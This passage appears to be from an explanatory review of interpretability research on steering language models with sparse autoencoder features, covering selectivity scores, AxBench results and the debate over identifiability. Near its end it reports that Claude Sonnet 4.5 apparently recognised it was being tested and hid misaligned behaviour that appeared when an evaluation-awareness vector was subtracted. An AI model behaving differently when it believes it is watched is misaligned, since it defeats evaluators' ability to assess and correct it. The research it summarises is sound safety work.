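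The scores can also make steering look worse than it is. For a tense feature, the denominator adds up the effects on nine values (two for voice, three for sentiment and four for domain). A selectivity of 0.45 therefore means the average unintended effect is about a quarter of the intended one. Making "science" more likely also makes the other domains less likely, and the sum counts all of these changes. Adding a fifth concept to the test could lower the scores but not raise them, so they can't be compared directly with scores from tests that use other lists of concepts.

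Correlated training data had no consistent effect. For Top-K SAEs, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in Pythia but increased it in Gemma.

### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also strengthened two features at once. They call the features disjoint if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Over a range of steering strengths, the sums predicted the actual changes with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00.

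Two features can pass this test even if each changes several concepts. Suppose that strengthening the "past" feature raises the log-odds of "past" by 3 and of "positive" by 1, while strengthening the "positive" feature raises them by 0.5 and 2. If strengthening both raises them by 3.5 and 3, the sums of the separate effects, then the features don't interact, even though each changes both concepts.

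Steering adds a vector to the activations. If the later layers respond roughly linearly to such changes, the effects of two vectors add up whichever way the vectors point. Additivity is therefore evidence about the later layers, not about whether each vector carries one concept. It may be trivial for sparse shift autoencoders, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the last layer, which is also the probe's input. If they steered there too, the probe's linear scores had to add up.

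Additivity could still help someone change only the tense. In the example, strengthening "past" fully and weakening "positive" by half as much would raise the log-odds of "past" by 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 and leave those of "positive" unchanged (1 − 1 = 0). But this requires measuring the effects on every concept that should stay the same.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their text is much narrower than ordinary language and that they tested only four concepts, all categorical rather than continuous. Both models are also tiny by current standards. The experiment shows that good correlational scores don't guarantee selective steering, but not how often steering goes wrong in practice.

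### Five hundred concepts, one at a time

Larger tests exist, but they mostly examine one concept at a time. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain them.

The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model gives the output three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

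| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
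| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so their high MCC in the four-concept experiment is no reason to expect them to steer well.

AxBench penalises steering that makes a text incoherent, but not steering that adds the right concept and also changes the tense. The MIB benchmark, from Mueller and colleagues, covers a wider range of models and tasks, including grade-school science questions. Its largest model is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. MIB too tests how well methods locate one causal variable at a time, although its RAVEL task involves separating a city's attributes.

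### Features that detect and features that control

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation for the gap between detection and steering in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that its direction would promote most if it fed directly into the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear on this list. To get its output score, they strengthen the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how likely a listed token becomes.

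Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced fluent text about hair. Features that detect concepts in the input were most common in the first half of the network, while features that control the output were most common in the last third.

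Removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the AxBench steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and her co-authors describe is relative to the lower SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Because each AxBench concept comes from one SAE feature, removing features also removes the hardest concepts, which the other methods still had to handle.

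Mueller and colleagues repeated the four-concept experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the output probe. These features had much larger effects than the original ones, but their selectivity and independence were slightly lower. A poor choice of features therefore doesn't explain the low selectivity in the first experiment.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defend SAEs. They matched SAE features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Selecting features without the output score made only a modest difference. A feature that detects a concept therefore seems more likely to control it too when the feature closely matches a simple topic. However, the test favours such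 features because it uses only the best matches, and it doesn't measure effects on other topics. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports less favourable results. It compares a coefficient used to select features with the measured effect of small steering changes. In four sets of features with the largest coefficients, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the steering effect, and between 21 and 50 per cent of the coefficients had the wrong sign. An attribution score predicted the steering effects much better.

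Hoang and colleagues found that the effect of removing a feature also depends on its role. Removing a feature for a stored fact, such as a city's country, more often changed the model's output in only a few directions. The effects were widely scattered when the feature was for an operation, such as copying an earlier word, presumably because the word to copy changes with the prompt. Averaging over many sentences can hide this variation.

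Tests that use large steering changes also need a control that steers unrelated features by the same amount. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering three chosen features strongly downwards produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples. Five unrelated sets of three features, steered equally hard, never produced it in 360 samples, but one of these sets made more than half of the outputs degenerate. The placeholder text was specific to the chosen features, unlike general damage to the outputs.

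### Does steering have to identify the concept?

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues accept that a steering vector which changes the output gives some control over the model. Before calling it the variable the model uses for a concept, they also require it to work on new kinds of text, affect only a limited part of the model's behaviour and combine predictably with other changes. By these standards, the SAE features in the four-concept experiment do well at combining predictably but badly at limiting their effects.

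Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. In about half, the wording could suggest more than the evidence supported, for example by saying that a component "encodes" something when the experiment had shown only that changing the component affects the output. This estimate is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads such verbs.

The precision they require depends on the purpose. Editing a single fact may require identifying individual coordinates, whereas steering may only require identifying the right group of them. They also cite Miller and colleagues (2026), who reduced interference between interventions by training features to be closer to perpendicular.

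Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a method can be useful without identifying what the model uses. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore recommends trying the simplest method first and judging methods by their results on concrete tasks that stand in for the real goal.

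Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task matters only if it carries over to other situations, and that identifiability theory specifies which assumptions to check. Both sides cite the failure of SAE-based probes on new kinds of data. Google DeepMind sees it as showing the value of practical tests, which exposed the problem, while Joshi and colleagues see it as showing that the training data had not determined which features would generalise. The pragmatic approach has its own safeguard, which is to keep testing whether success on the task still reflects progress toward the goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

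The Sonnet example partly supports the pragmatic view, because a crude vector exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed. But the 8 per cent figure is informative only if the vector reduced the model's awareness of being tested without itself making the model behave worse. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. This requires measuring more concepts than the one the vector is supposed to change, though not a full account of the model's concepts.
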